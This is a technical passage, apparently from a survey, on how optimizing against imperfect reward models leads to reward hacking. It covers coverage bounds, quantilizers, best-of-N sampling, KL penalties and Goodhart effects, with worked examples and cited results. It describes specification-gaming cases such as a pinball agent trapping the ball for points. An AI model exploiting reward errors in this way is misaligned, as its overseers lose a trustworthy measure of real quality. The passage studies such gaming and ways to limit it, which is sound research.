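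In the example, the policy confined to the overrated set has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which is exactly the policy's average error. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality here because w and e are proportional, since both are constant inside the set and zero outside it.

A policy can also shift only partly toward the overrated set. The policies below change how often an output comes from that set, but keep the relative frequencies of outputs within the set and of outputs outside it.

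| Share of outputs from the overrated set | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (reference policy) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 1.98 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 101 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is a hundred times too high for the reference policy but nearly exact from the third row on. A shift of 0.6 nats is enough to raise the average error to ten times the root mean squared error.

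Applying the bound to both terms of the two-term bound gives

regret ≤ √(C_c × ε²) + √(C_o × ε²)

where C_c belongs to the comparator and C_o to the optimized policy. One reasonable comparator samples only from the best 1% of correctly scored outputs. Its coverage coefficient is about 100, so its term is at most 0.1. The optimizer determines C_o, however, and in the example it drives that term up to 1. To guarantee an average error of 0.05 for a policy with a coverage coefficient of 100, the root mean squared error has to be 0.005 or less. For a coefficient of 10,000, it has to be 0.0005.

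The mean squared error also doesn't depend on the direction of a mistake. If the reward model underrated the same set by 1, giving a score of 0 to outputs worth 1, its mean squared error would still be 0.0001. A maximizer would avoid the set and lose almost nothing, because it could find other outputs worth nearly 1.

### A limit that applies to every algorithm

Some of this loss is unavoidable however one uses the reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any reference policy, any algorithm and any C from 16 up to the largest coverage coefficient that a policy can have, there is a case with

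regret ≥ ¼ √(C × ε²)

A case consists of a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε², and a comparator whose coverage coefficient is at most C.

Two cases show where such a limit comes from. Suppose the reward model gives every output 0.5, and this is correct for all of them except a group with a total probability of 1%. The true reward of this group is either 0.6 or 0.4, and in both cases the mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The algorithm receives identical scores in both cases, so it returns an output from the group with the same probability p. If the group's true reward is 0.6, a comparator that always picks from the group does better than the algorithm by 0.1 × (1 − p). If it is 0.4, a comparator that avoids the group does better by 0.1 × p. At least one of these losses is 0.05 or more. More computation doesn't help, because distinguishing the two cases requires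 new information about the true reward.

The limit depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, C, but the loss from plain maximization depends on which outputs the optimizer selects. Huang and colleagues give a pessimistic algorithm whose regret stays within a constant factor of √(C × ε²), so the extra loss from plain maximization is avoidable in principle. They also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest description of a reward model, in which case the bounds would be conservative for many real reward models.

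### Quantilizers

A more direct remedy is to cap the density ratio. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy that does this, called a quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by score, keeps the top-scoring outputs that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and samples from them in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, one can approximate this by drawing 1,000 outputs from the reference policy and returning one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

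Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee and its proof. Keeping a fraction q multiplies the probability of each kept output by at most 1/q, and all others drop to zero. So for any cost c(y) that is never negative,

E_quantilizer[c] = Σ π_quantilizer(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) c(y) = E_ref[c] / q

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference policy's, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This bound is useful even if nobody knows what the cost is or which outputs incur it, as long as the reference policy rarely incurs it.

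In the running example the cost is the amount of overrating, which averages 0.0001 under the reference policy.

| q | Share of outputs from the overrated set | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference policy) | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

With q = 0.01, Taylor's guarantee limits the average overrating to 0.01, which is the actual value here. The coverage bound gives 0.1 for the same policy because it uses only the average density ratio and the mean squared error. Capping the ratio everywhere allows a bound based on the average error, which is much smaller than the root mean squared error when mistakes are rare and large.

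*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that can settle in any state it likes. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ. The analysis assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify. If one state in 10,000 shows a false reward and δ is 0.99, at most 1% of the qualifying states have false rewards, and the rest really give at least 0.99. The agent's expected reward is therefore at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Ordinary maximizing agents can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. The paper also shows that two common ways of randomizing choices, soft-max and ε-greedy, have no comparable guarantee.

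The guarantee depends on costs never being negative. A reward model whose errors cancel on average doesn't meet this condition. Suppose it overrates 1% of outputs by 0.99 and underrates the rest by 0.01. The errors average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might sample only from the overrated 1%. Carey extends the theorem to reward models that underrate outputs by at most some known amount, and the example above reaches the extended bound exactly. If the underrating has no limit but the overrating does, the best guarantee comes from either full maximization or imitation of the reference policy. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

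Quantilizers also need an assumption about the reference policy. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post on the same framework, defends it: a teacher who specifies a reward function may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. This is plausible for careful human demonstrations, but less so for a language model whose ordinary outputs share a flaw that the reward model misses, since the reference cost is then already large.

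### What a quantilizer gives up

The cap applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. If the reference policy finds an excellent solution once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 returns it at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model scores it correctly. Taylor proved that no policy with the same worst-case protection can get a higher score, so avoiding this loss requires accepting more risk or learning more about the reward model's errors.

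The best q in the running example is about 0.014, but calculating it requires knowing how often the reference policy produces overrated outputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this as an open question about quantilizers, along with how to choose an acceptable risk and where to get a trustworthy reference distribution. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports stopping partway more generally. It proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy does worse than an uninformed baseline unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. An optimizer held close enough to the baseline policies can still beat the baseline.

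A quantilizer's protection weakens over repeated decisions. If a disaster requires a particular sequence of ten actions, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks each action separately, the sequence can become 10¹⁰ times more likely. Ranking complete sequences limits the factor to 10, but the agent then has to compare whole plans in advance. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

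Carey tested quantilizers that learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving ahead. In another, a car earned proxy reward for being far to the right, while its real task was to reach a finish line quickly. The third was a pinball game in which players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning on the proxy reward scored badly on the true reward in all three tasks, and quantilizers scored better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitating all the human play in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

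Pinball was the only task where the theorem's guarantee applied, but the method didn't work best there. A lack of data may be part of the reason. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring games, and the top 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games. Language models avoid this problem because developers can sample from them as often as they like.

### Reward models fitted to few comparisons

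Rare outputs are also where a reward model trained on human preferences is likely to be wrong. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study the standard way of fitting a reward model to such preferences. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The typical error in the reward gaps between compared outputs then shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. Yet they construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

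A simpler case shows how both statements can be true. Output X has a true reward of 1, and outputs Y and Z have a true reward of 0. People compare X with Y 9,999 times and Z with Y once. Since Y and Z are equally good, Z wins its only comparison half the time. When it does, the fit pushes Z's score as high as the developer allows. If scores must lie between 0 and 3, Y gets 0, X gets about 1 and Z gets 3. A maximizer then returns Z, for a regret of 1. This happens about half the time, so the expected regret is about 0.5, and another million comparisons of X with Y wouldn't change it. But the error on Z affects one comparison in 10,000, so the root mean squared error in the reward gaps is only about 0.04.

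Zhu and colleagues replace the plain score with a pessimistic one, the lowest true reward consistent with the evidence. Z's single win is consistent with a very low reward, because even an output 2 points worse than Y would beat it 12% of the time. X has been compared with Y many times, so its advantage is uncertain by only about 0.05, and the pessimistic policy returns X. In their four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret falls at least as fast as 1/√n, with high probability.

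This result depends on how well the comparison data cover the best output. If Z were really the best output, a pessimistic policy would still not choose it until people had compared it more often. The general bound therefore grows with a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on its dependence on that measure, d and n by more than a constant factor. The constants can be large, because the bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward the model can assign. That factor is about 150 for a limit of 5 and 22,000 for a limit of 10. The theory also suggests next labeling comparisons of outputs whose differences the existing data cover worst.

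### Whether language models cover good outputs

For questions with a checkable answer, the coverage coefficient is simple to calculate. The natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, every correct answer has a density ratio of 1/p, so C = 1/p. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has C = 5. If the reward model's root mean squared error is 0.01, the bound on the comparator's average error is then 0.02. For a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries, the bound is 0.32. Huang and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which standard language models covered good answers to standard tasks well enough for repeated sampling to help.

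Essays, conversations and long proofs are harder to cover because small differences multiply over the length of an output. If a better policy makes each of 1,000 chosen tokens 1% more likely, the density ratio of the whole output is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Sriraman and Block argue that because models now write such long outputs, a reasonable comparator is unlikely to have uniformly bounded density ratios unless outputs are scored only as right or wrong. They use a weaker condition that allows a few extreme ratios.

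Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, develop a closely related measure, the coverage profile. For each N, it gives the share of a target policy's outputs whose density ratio to the model is at least N. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed when the selection uses the true reward. The profile is also useful with an imperfect reward model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, splitting the target's outputs at a density ratio of N and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to those below it gives

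average error under the target ≤ (share with ratio at least N) + √(N × ε²)

Suppose 2% of a good policy's outputs have a ratio of 100 or more. With a root mean squared error of 0.01, the limit is then 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, however extreme the ratios in that 2% are. The coverage coefficient for the same policy could be in the millions.

Ordinary language-model training tends to give a good coverage profile. For example, suppose that one text in 10,000 gives a certain answer and that a training set of 1,000 texts contains none of these. A model fitted to the observed frequencies gives the answer zero probability, which makes the KL divergence from the data to the model infinite. But the model misses only one text in 10,000, so the coverage profile is at most 0.0001 for every N above 1. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this for next-token training. In experiments on a graph reasoning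 task, the KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to sequence length, while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

In the same task, however, coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the KL divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the best training loss wasn't necessarily the best one to optimize. The experiments used one synthetic task, and the theory assumes that the training data contain good answers reasonably often. For open-ended writing, nobody can measure the profile directly, because it depends on the target policy's unknown probabilities.

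Good coverage also doesn't protect against plain maximization. The reference policy in the running example covers its best outputs well, yet the maximizer still ends up in the overrated set. A maximizer is safe only if no bad output scores higher than the best good ones. Huang and colleagues checked this for one grade-school mathematics problem, using about 20,000 responses from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. With the best of their four reward models, the top-scoring correct response scored higher than every incorrect one, so picking the top response would have been safe among those 20,000.

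## Best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N outputs drawn from the reference policy. An output can be returned only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability under the reference policy. The density ratio between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy is therefore at most N for every output. A small N limits the harm from rare outputs whose reward is overestimated, but it also makes rare good outputs hard to find.

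### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's root mean squared error on reference outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ C/N + √N × ε

The second term accounts for the loss from picking overrated outputs, and it follows from the coverage bound. If no density ratio exceeds N, the coverage coefficient can't exceed N either, so the average error on the selected outputs is at most √(N × ε²).

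The first term is the reward lost by missing good outputs. The N draws could be used to imitate the comparator by accepting each draw with a probability proportional to its density ratio. This works for outputs with a ratio below about N, but outputs with a higher ratio come up too rarely. Since the comparator's average ratio is C, at most C/N of its outputs have a ratio above N. Missing all of them lowers the average reward by at most C/N, because no output has a reward above 1. Best-of-N takes the top-scoring output from the same draws, so its score is at least as high as the imitation's, and the two-term bound on regret applies.

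With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound changes with N as follows.

| N | Missing good outputs (C/N) | Picking overrated ones (√N × ε) | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1.00 |

Setting the two terms equal gives N^(3/2) = C/ε, so

N = (C/ε)^(2/3) and regret ≤ 2 × (C × ε²)^(1/3)

In the example, N is 100 and the bound is 0.2. Minimizing the sum exactly gives N = 159 and lowers the bound only to 0.19. The full theorem also multiplies C by log(1/ε), which is about 4.6 here. This would raise N to about 280 and the bound to 0.33.

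The best possible method has a regret of about √C × ε, or 0.03, again leaving out constants. Its relative advantage over best-of-N grows as reward models improve. Cutting the regret bound to 1/10 requires reducing the reward model's error to 1/10 for the best method, but to about 1/32 for best-of-N.

### Why tuning N doesn't close the gap

Losses on the order of √N × ε can actually occur. Suppose 99% of outputs are worth 0.5 and are scored correctly, while the other 1% are worth 0.4 but score just above 0.5. The root mean squared error is about 0.01. With N = 100, the sample includes at least one overrated output 63% of the time, and best-of-N then selects one, so its output is worth about 0.06 less on average than the reference policy's.

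A larger N can do more damage if the overrated outputs are rarer and worse. Suppose they come up once in 2,500 draws and are worth 0. The root mean squared error is still about 0.01, but with N = 2,500 the loss is about 0.32. In both cases, the loss is 63% of √N × ε. Huang and colleagues prove that for every N, until the loss reaches the full range of rewards, there are problems with a regret this large, up to logarithmic factors.

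For any one reward model, though, the loss eventually stops growing. In the first case it can't exceed 0.1, however large N becomes, because no output is overrated by more than that. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that depends on the maximum error. This bound is more useful than √N × ε if N is very large and the maximum error is known, which is rarely the case for language models.

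Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-N can do poorly when N is small. Suppose the reference policy produces an excellent output, worth 1, once in 40,000 draws, and all other outputs are worth 0. The comparator returns an excellent output 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, so its coverage coefficient is only about 5. Best-of-100 finds an excellent output 0.25% of the time, so its regret is 0.0075. More generally, for N up to about 1/ε, any method that draws N outputs can have a regret of about 1/N.

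The two lower bounds, 1/N and √N × ε, cross at N = ε^(−2/3), where both equal ε^(2/3). Whatever N is, one of them is at least that large. With ε = 0.001 and a small coverage coefficient, the lowest regret best-of-N can guarantee is therefore about 0.01, while the best method can guarantee about 0.001. However, the problem that forces this much regret may be different for each N. By the theorem, no rule that sets N using only C and ε can guarantee lower regret, but someone who knew more about the reward model's errors could still choose a better N.

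### When no density ratio is large

The guarantee improves if the comparator's density ratio is at most C for every output, and not just on average. The chance of missing good outputs then falls exponentially:

regret ≤ e^(−N/C) + √N × ε

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, setting N to C × log(1/ε), or 46, gives a bound of 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.08. This bound matches that of the best possible method up to a logarithmic factor.

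Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition, because all correct answers have the same density ratio. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, 46 draws will all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-N often did about as well as their optimal algorithm in tests that marked answers right or wrong. They expect a bigger gap between the two where graders check a whole proof, because the best policy would then favor some outputs far more strongly than others.

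### Win rate instead of expected reward

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by changing how they measure both error and regret. They question whether a numerical true reward means much when people only ever say which of two outputs they prefer. So they use pairwise error, here written δ, and measure regret as a loss of win rate against the reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

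win-rate regret ≤ N × δ + excess(N)

The first term holds because best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, and each disagreement about a pair accounts for at most one lost comparison. The excess is the probability mass the comparator would lose if every density ratio above N were capped at N. It is at most C/N, and zero if no ratio exceeds N. With C = 10 and δ = 0.001, the best N is about 100 and the bound is about 0.2.

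They also prove that no method can guarantee much less. For any method, there is a group of outputs with total probability δ under the reference policy that the method returns at most 2δ of the time. If the scores of those outputs are too low, the pairwise error is still at most δ, but a comparator that returns them M times as often as the reference policy gains a win-rate advantage of roughly M × δ. The lower bound is the smallest value of M × δ + excess(M) over all M, up to a constant factor. Best-of-N with the right N comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

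This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a rare, very valuable output affects expected reward much more than win rate. Suppose ordinary outputs are worth between 0 and 0.001, and one output in 10,000 is worth 1. The reward model scores the ordinary outputs correctly but gives the valuable ones 0. Its root mean squared error is 0.01 and its pairwise error is about 0.0002. Best-of-100 almost always returns an ordinary output, which beats about 99% of reference outputs. A policy that always returned a valuable output would beat nearly 100% of them. The win-rate regret is therefore about 0.01, but the regret in expected reward is about 0.999. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds rely on errors about rare but valuable outputs, and that these errors have little effect on win rate.

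When answers are either right or wrong, a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy is always a gain of 5 points in win rate, so the two measures agree. Tuned best-of-N is close to optimal under both.

### Sampling from the top 1/M

Even when judged by win rate, best-of-N gets worse if N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that draws N outputs and returns one at random from the top-scoring N/M. As N grows, this approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M. They arrive at it by a different route, as the policy that maximizes the score minus a penalty for density ratios above M. Its bound is

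win-rate regret ≤ M × δ + excess(M) + 1/N

Only the last term depends on N, so more draws can only improve the guarantee.

In the spiked model from the first table, best-of-N reaches its highest true reward, 7.12, at N = 9 and falls to 3.56 at N = 100. The variant with M = 9 is identical to best-of-N at N = 9, but its true reward approaches 7.37 as the number of draws grows. About 9% of its outputs are then D, the overrated output, and nearly all the rest are C, the best output.

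The variant still requires choosing M, which is as hard as choosing N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain more common wherever a decline at large N isn't a concern. Their variant also does no better than best-of-N at finding rare, highly valuable outputs. But they prove that the algorithm that is optimal for expected reward, even at its best setting, can do worse than their variant on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

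Developers often measure win rate against a different model, such as GPT-4, instead of the reference policy. The bounds then grow in proportion to the largest density ratio between that model and the reference policy. For long outputs, this ratio can be so large that the bounds no longer guarantee anything.

### Which measure suits which use

Win rate makes sense for a chat assistant whose users compare two ordinary answers, since developers can observe those comparisons. It is a poor measure when some mistakes are much worse than others. Two medical assistants could each lose 10% of comparisons, one because its answers are slightly less clear and the other because it recommends dangerous doses. Giving a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times would lower an assistant's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

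Expected reward can reflect this difference and the value of a rare discovery, but only if someone puts numbers on the harm or benefit. Pairwise comparisons provide little information about large gaps in reward, so a developer who cares about rare disasters can't rely on a low pairwise error or on the proof that best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate. A developer who only needs the right answer to a mathematics question can use either expected reward or win rate.

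### Finding the turning point from labeled outputs

The formulas for the best N require C and either ε or δ, which nobody knows for a new prompt. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know when the decline begins, especially for individual prompts. If a developer can find the true reward of a sample of outputs, though, the whole curve follows from a formula. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of best-of-N as

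V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du

where u runs from 0 to 1 and Q(u) is the average true reward of outputs whose score is at percentile u. The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the highest percentile among N draws. At N = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time, so an average over all outputs can miss the part of the reward model that matters.

For the spiked model, Q rises by 2 at the 50th percentile and again at the 80th, then drops by 7 at the 99th. A jump at percentile u contributes its size times u^N × (1 − u) to the gain from one more draw:

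V(N + 1) − V(N) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5^N + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8^N − 7 × 0.01 × 0.99^N

This is 0.006 at N = 8 and −0.008 at N = 9, so the best N is 9.

Stopping at the first decline is correct if Q has a single peak. Gui and colleagues prove that V never has more turning points than Q, but V can have several if Q does. Suppose the spiked model also had an output E that came up once in 100,000 draws, with a score of 10 and a true reward of 10. True reward would still fall after N = 9, but it would then rise to nearly 10 by N = 1,000,000. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that V has at most one turning point for any true reward, but this example shows that their claim is too broad.

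Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the N at which the slope of V is zero, using outputs with known true rewards or ratings from a stronger and more expensive judge. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks randomly among the N draws but gives higher-scoring ones a greater chance. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the reward model wrong only about the top-scoring ones. When the errors covered the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onward. This test favors the method because they knew the true reward of every response.

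Testing a limited number of outputs per prompt cannot show that a larger N is safe. A hidden reward model defect that affects one output in 10,000 changes V(100) by at most 1% of the range of rewards, but it can determine almost all of V(100,000). A developer who has tested 256 outputs per prompt has evidence only up to N = 256.

Within that range, declines in accuracy may be uncommon. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two mathematics benchmarks and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, accuracy had no statistically clear decline in any of the eight pairings of reward model and benchmark. The clearest decline came when one reward model was given only the answers, with accuracy peaking at N = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by N = 256.

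They also tested a practical rule on public data with 32 responses per prompt. The rule caps N if the four top-scoring responses are worse than average on one half of the data, and they used the other half to check whether the cap helps. Failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. Having four worse-than-average top responses predicted where a cap would help about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy. Because the test stopped at 32 responses, it can't show how common declines are at larger N.

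### Choosing N for a single prompt

Labeled outputs do little to help choose N for a single new prompt. A developer who knew the true rewards of the candidate outputs could return the best one and ignore the reward model. In practice, the developer has to choose N based on similar prompts, which may need very different values. If a policy solves one problem half the time and another once in 1,000 tries, the formula for right and wrong answers with ε = 0.01 gives an N of about 9 for the first and 4,600 for the second. At N = 4,600, the bound on the loss from overrated answers is 0.68.

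In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 75 candidate movements at a time from a robot policy and scored them with a physics simulator to which they had added errors. Across 60 simulated tasks and three kinds of error, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with an increase to 49.8% when the simulator was accurate.

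Some tasks got much worse even though the average improved. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion of the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, completion of a soda-handover task fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. The researchers picked these cases because the effect was large, so the cases don't show how common such declines are. The soda result also rests on only ten attempts at each N. Soft best-of-N helped under all three kinds of error, but no single setting was best for all of them.

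Some methods choose N separately for each prompt, using only the scores. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses the scores so far to estimate how much another draw is likely to add, and stops when the gain no longer justifies the extra computation. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) calculates that an ideal stopping rule, applied after every draw, can match the average score percentile of best-of-100 with about half the draws. These rules save computation but don't protect against errors in the score, because they still select for the same score as best-of-N.

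The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the top of the score distribution for each prompt and favors the highest scores less strongly when that shape suggests a greater risk. It outperformed fixed rules across several combinations of models and tasks. But you can't tell from the scores alone whether the top outputs are as good as their scores. If output D in the first table were really worth 9, the spiked model would be exactly right and a larger N would always be better. With D's actual value, the best N is 9, but the model's scores are the same in both cases.

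Another option is to reduce the harm from a large N. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract a penalty from a response's score when the network predicts its features poorly. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The network was trained only on mathematics, and the benefit carried over only partly to a set of varied reasoning tasks, where accuracy fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it.

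## Limits on policy change and the tails of the error

Unlike best-of-N, training has no built-in limit on density ratios, so developers usually cap or penalize the KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence is an average, so a few outputs can become much more likely even when it is small. The harm this can do depends on the tails of the reward model's error, meaning how often it makes very large errors on the reference policy's outputs.

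### What a KL cap guarantees

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on output y, minus its average over reference outputs. For any policy π and any positive number t, the entropy inequality (also called the Donsker–Varadhan inequality) gives

t × E_π[e] ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(t × e)]

where K is the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

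E_π[e] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves

E_π[e] ≤ σ√(2K)

A policy within 1 nat of the reference policy can therefore gain at most 1.41σ from error alone, and a policy within 10 nats can gain at most 4.47σ. Best-of-N comes close to this limit. At N = 60,000, where K is about 10, the largest of N normal errors averages about 4.25σ.

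*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses the same inequality to derive an upper limit on the gain in any reward. If the tails are somewhat heavier than those of a normal distribution, and close to those of an exponential distribution, the limit has an extra term proportional to K.

For errors like these, the KL bound is much tighter than the coverage bound. A policy's KL divergence K is at most the logarithm of its coverage coefficient, so if the coefficient is a million, K is at most 13.8 and the average error is at most 5.3σ. Under the coverage bound, the average error could be as large as 1,000 times the root mean squared error.

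But σ is the ordinary standard deviation only if the errors are normal. Otherwise, σ has to be large enough that log E_ref[exp(t × e)] stays below t²σ²/2 for every t. In the earlier example, where the reward model overrates one output in 10,000 by 1, the standard deviation is 0.01. With that as σ, the formula gives a limit of 0.011 at 0.6 nats, but the actual average error was 0.10. The smallest σ that meets the condition here is about 0.23.

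### Errors under a KL penalty

With a penalty instead of a cap, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much true reward this policy loses compared with one trained on the true reward at the same β. The formula contains exp(error/β), so the loss can grow exponentially as the penalty shrinks.

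Suppose the overrated set in the same example scores 2 instead of 1. Its outputs are still worth 0, and all other outputs still have correct scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of outputs from the overrated set | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 7% | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 96% | 0.04 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 eliminates almost all the true reward because the overrated outputs score well above the best correct ones. If they scored only 1, the same change in β would raise their share of the policy's outputs from 0.05% to 0.1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would draw 1% of its outputs from the overrated set with either score, because it uses only the ranking.

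Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to predict the gain in score before training, using only reference outputs. In their tests, fewer than 1,000 outputs per prompt were usually enough. But a sample of 1,000 would miss this overrated set 90% of the time. In those cases, the predicted average score for β = 0.1 would be 0.90, while the actual average is 1.95.

In the same experiments, best-of-N came close to the largest score gain possible at its KL divergence, for N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, two common training algorithms, gained much less. Policies with the same K can therefore differ greatly in how much score and error they have gained. Gao and colleagues likewise warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods, because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior substantially.

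### Independent, normally distributed errors

The limit σ√(2K) covers the worst case, in which the optimizer selects only for error. A high score usually reflects some real quality too. The simplest model of this is U = V + X, where U is the score, V is the true reward, and X is an error independent of V.

Suppose V and X are both normal. The average of V among outputs with a given score is then a straight-line function of the score, whose slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Since X is independent of V, that covariance is just Var(V), and so

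E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction at the end is the share of each gain in score that is real. If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X has a standard deviation of 1, the share is 4/5. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the share is 1/2, and a policy 10 nats from the reference can raise its score by at most 6.32, of which 3.16 is real.

Researchers call the lost share regressional Goodhart, after regression to the mean and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Under these assumptions, a positive share of any expected gain in score is true reward, so selecting harder for the score never lowers true reward on average. Gao and colleagues, who give the formula above, saw true reward fall in their experiments. They conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that some other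 effect is at work.

Correlation between V and X isn't enough to explain a fall if both remain normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that with a covariance of c the real share becomes

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c)

This is negative only if c is below −Var(V). But then the score and the true reward are negatively correlated among reference outputs, and a routine test of the reward model would reveal that.

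The correlation between score and true reward shrinks among the top-scoring outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that it falls to zero for normal errors, though extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the average true reward keeps rising. A near-zero correlation among the top outputs therefore doesn't mean that further selection is useless.

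### Heavy-tailed errors

A small KL divergence from the reference policy doesn't guarantee a small change in average score if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the scores of the reference policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

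Their proof constructs such a policy. Shift the scores so that their average is zero, and pick a high threshold t. Increase the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative frequencies, and scale down all other outputs slightly. Since the boosted outputs each score more than t, they raise the average score by about c or more. If F(t) is the reference policy's chance of exceeding t, the KL divergence is at most about

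(c/t) × log(1/F(t))

With heavy tails, for any positive a, log(1/F(t)) is smaller than a·t once t is large enough, so the KL divergence falls below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence tends to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), it stays near c. With a normal tail, the same gain requires more divergence as the threshold t rises.

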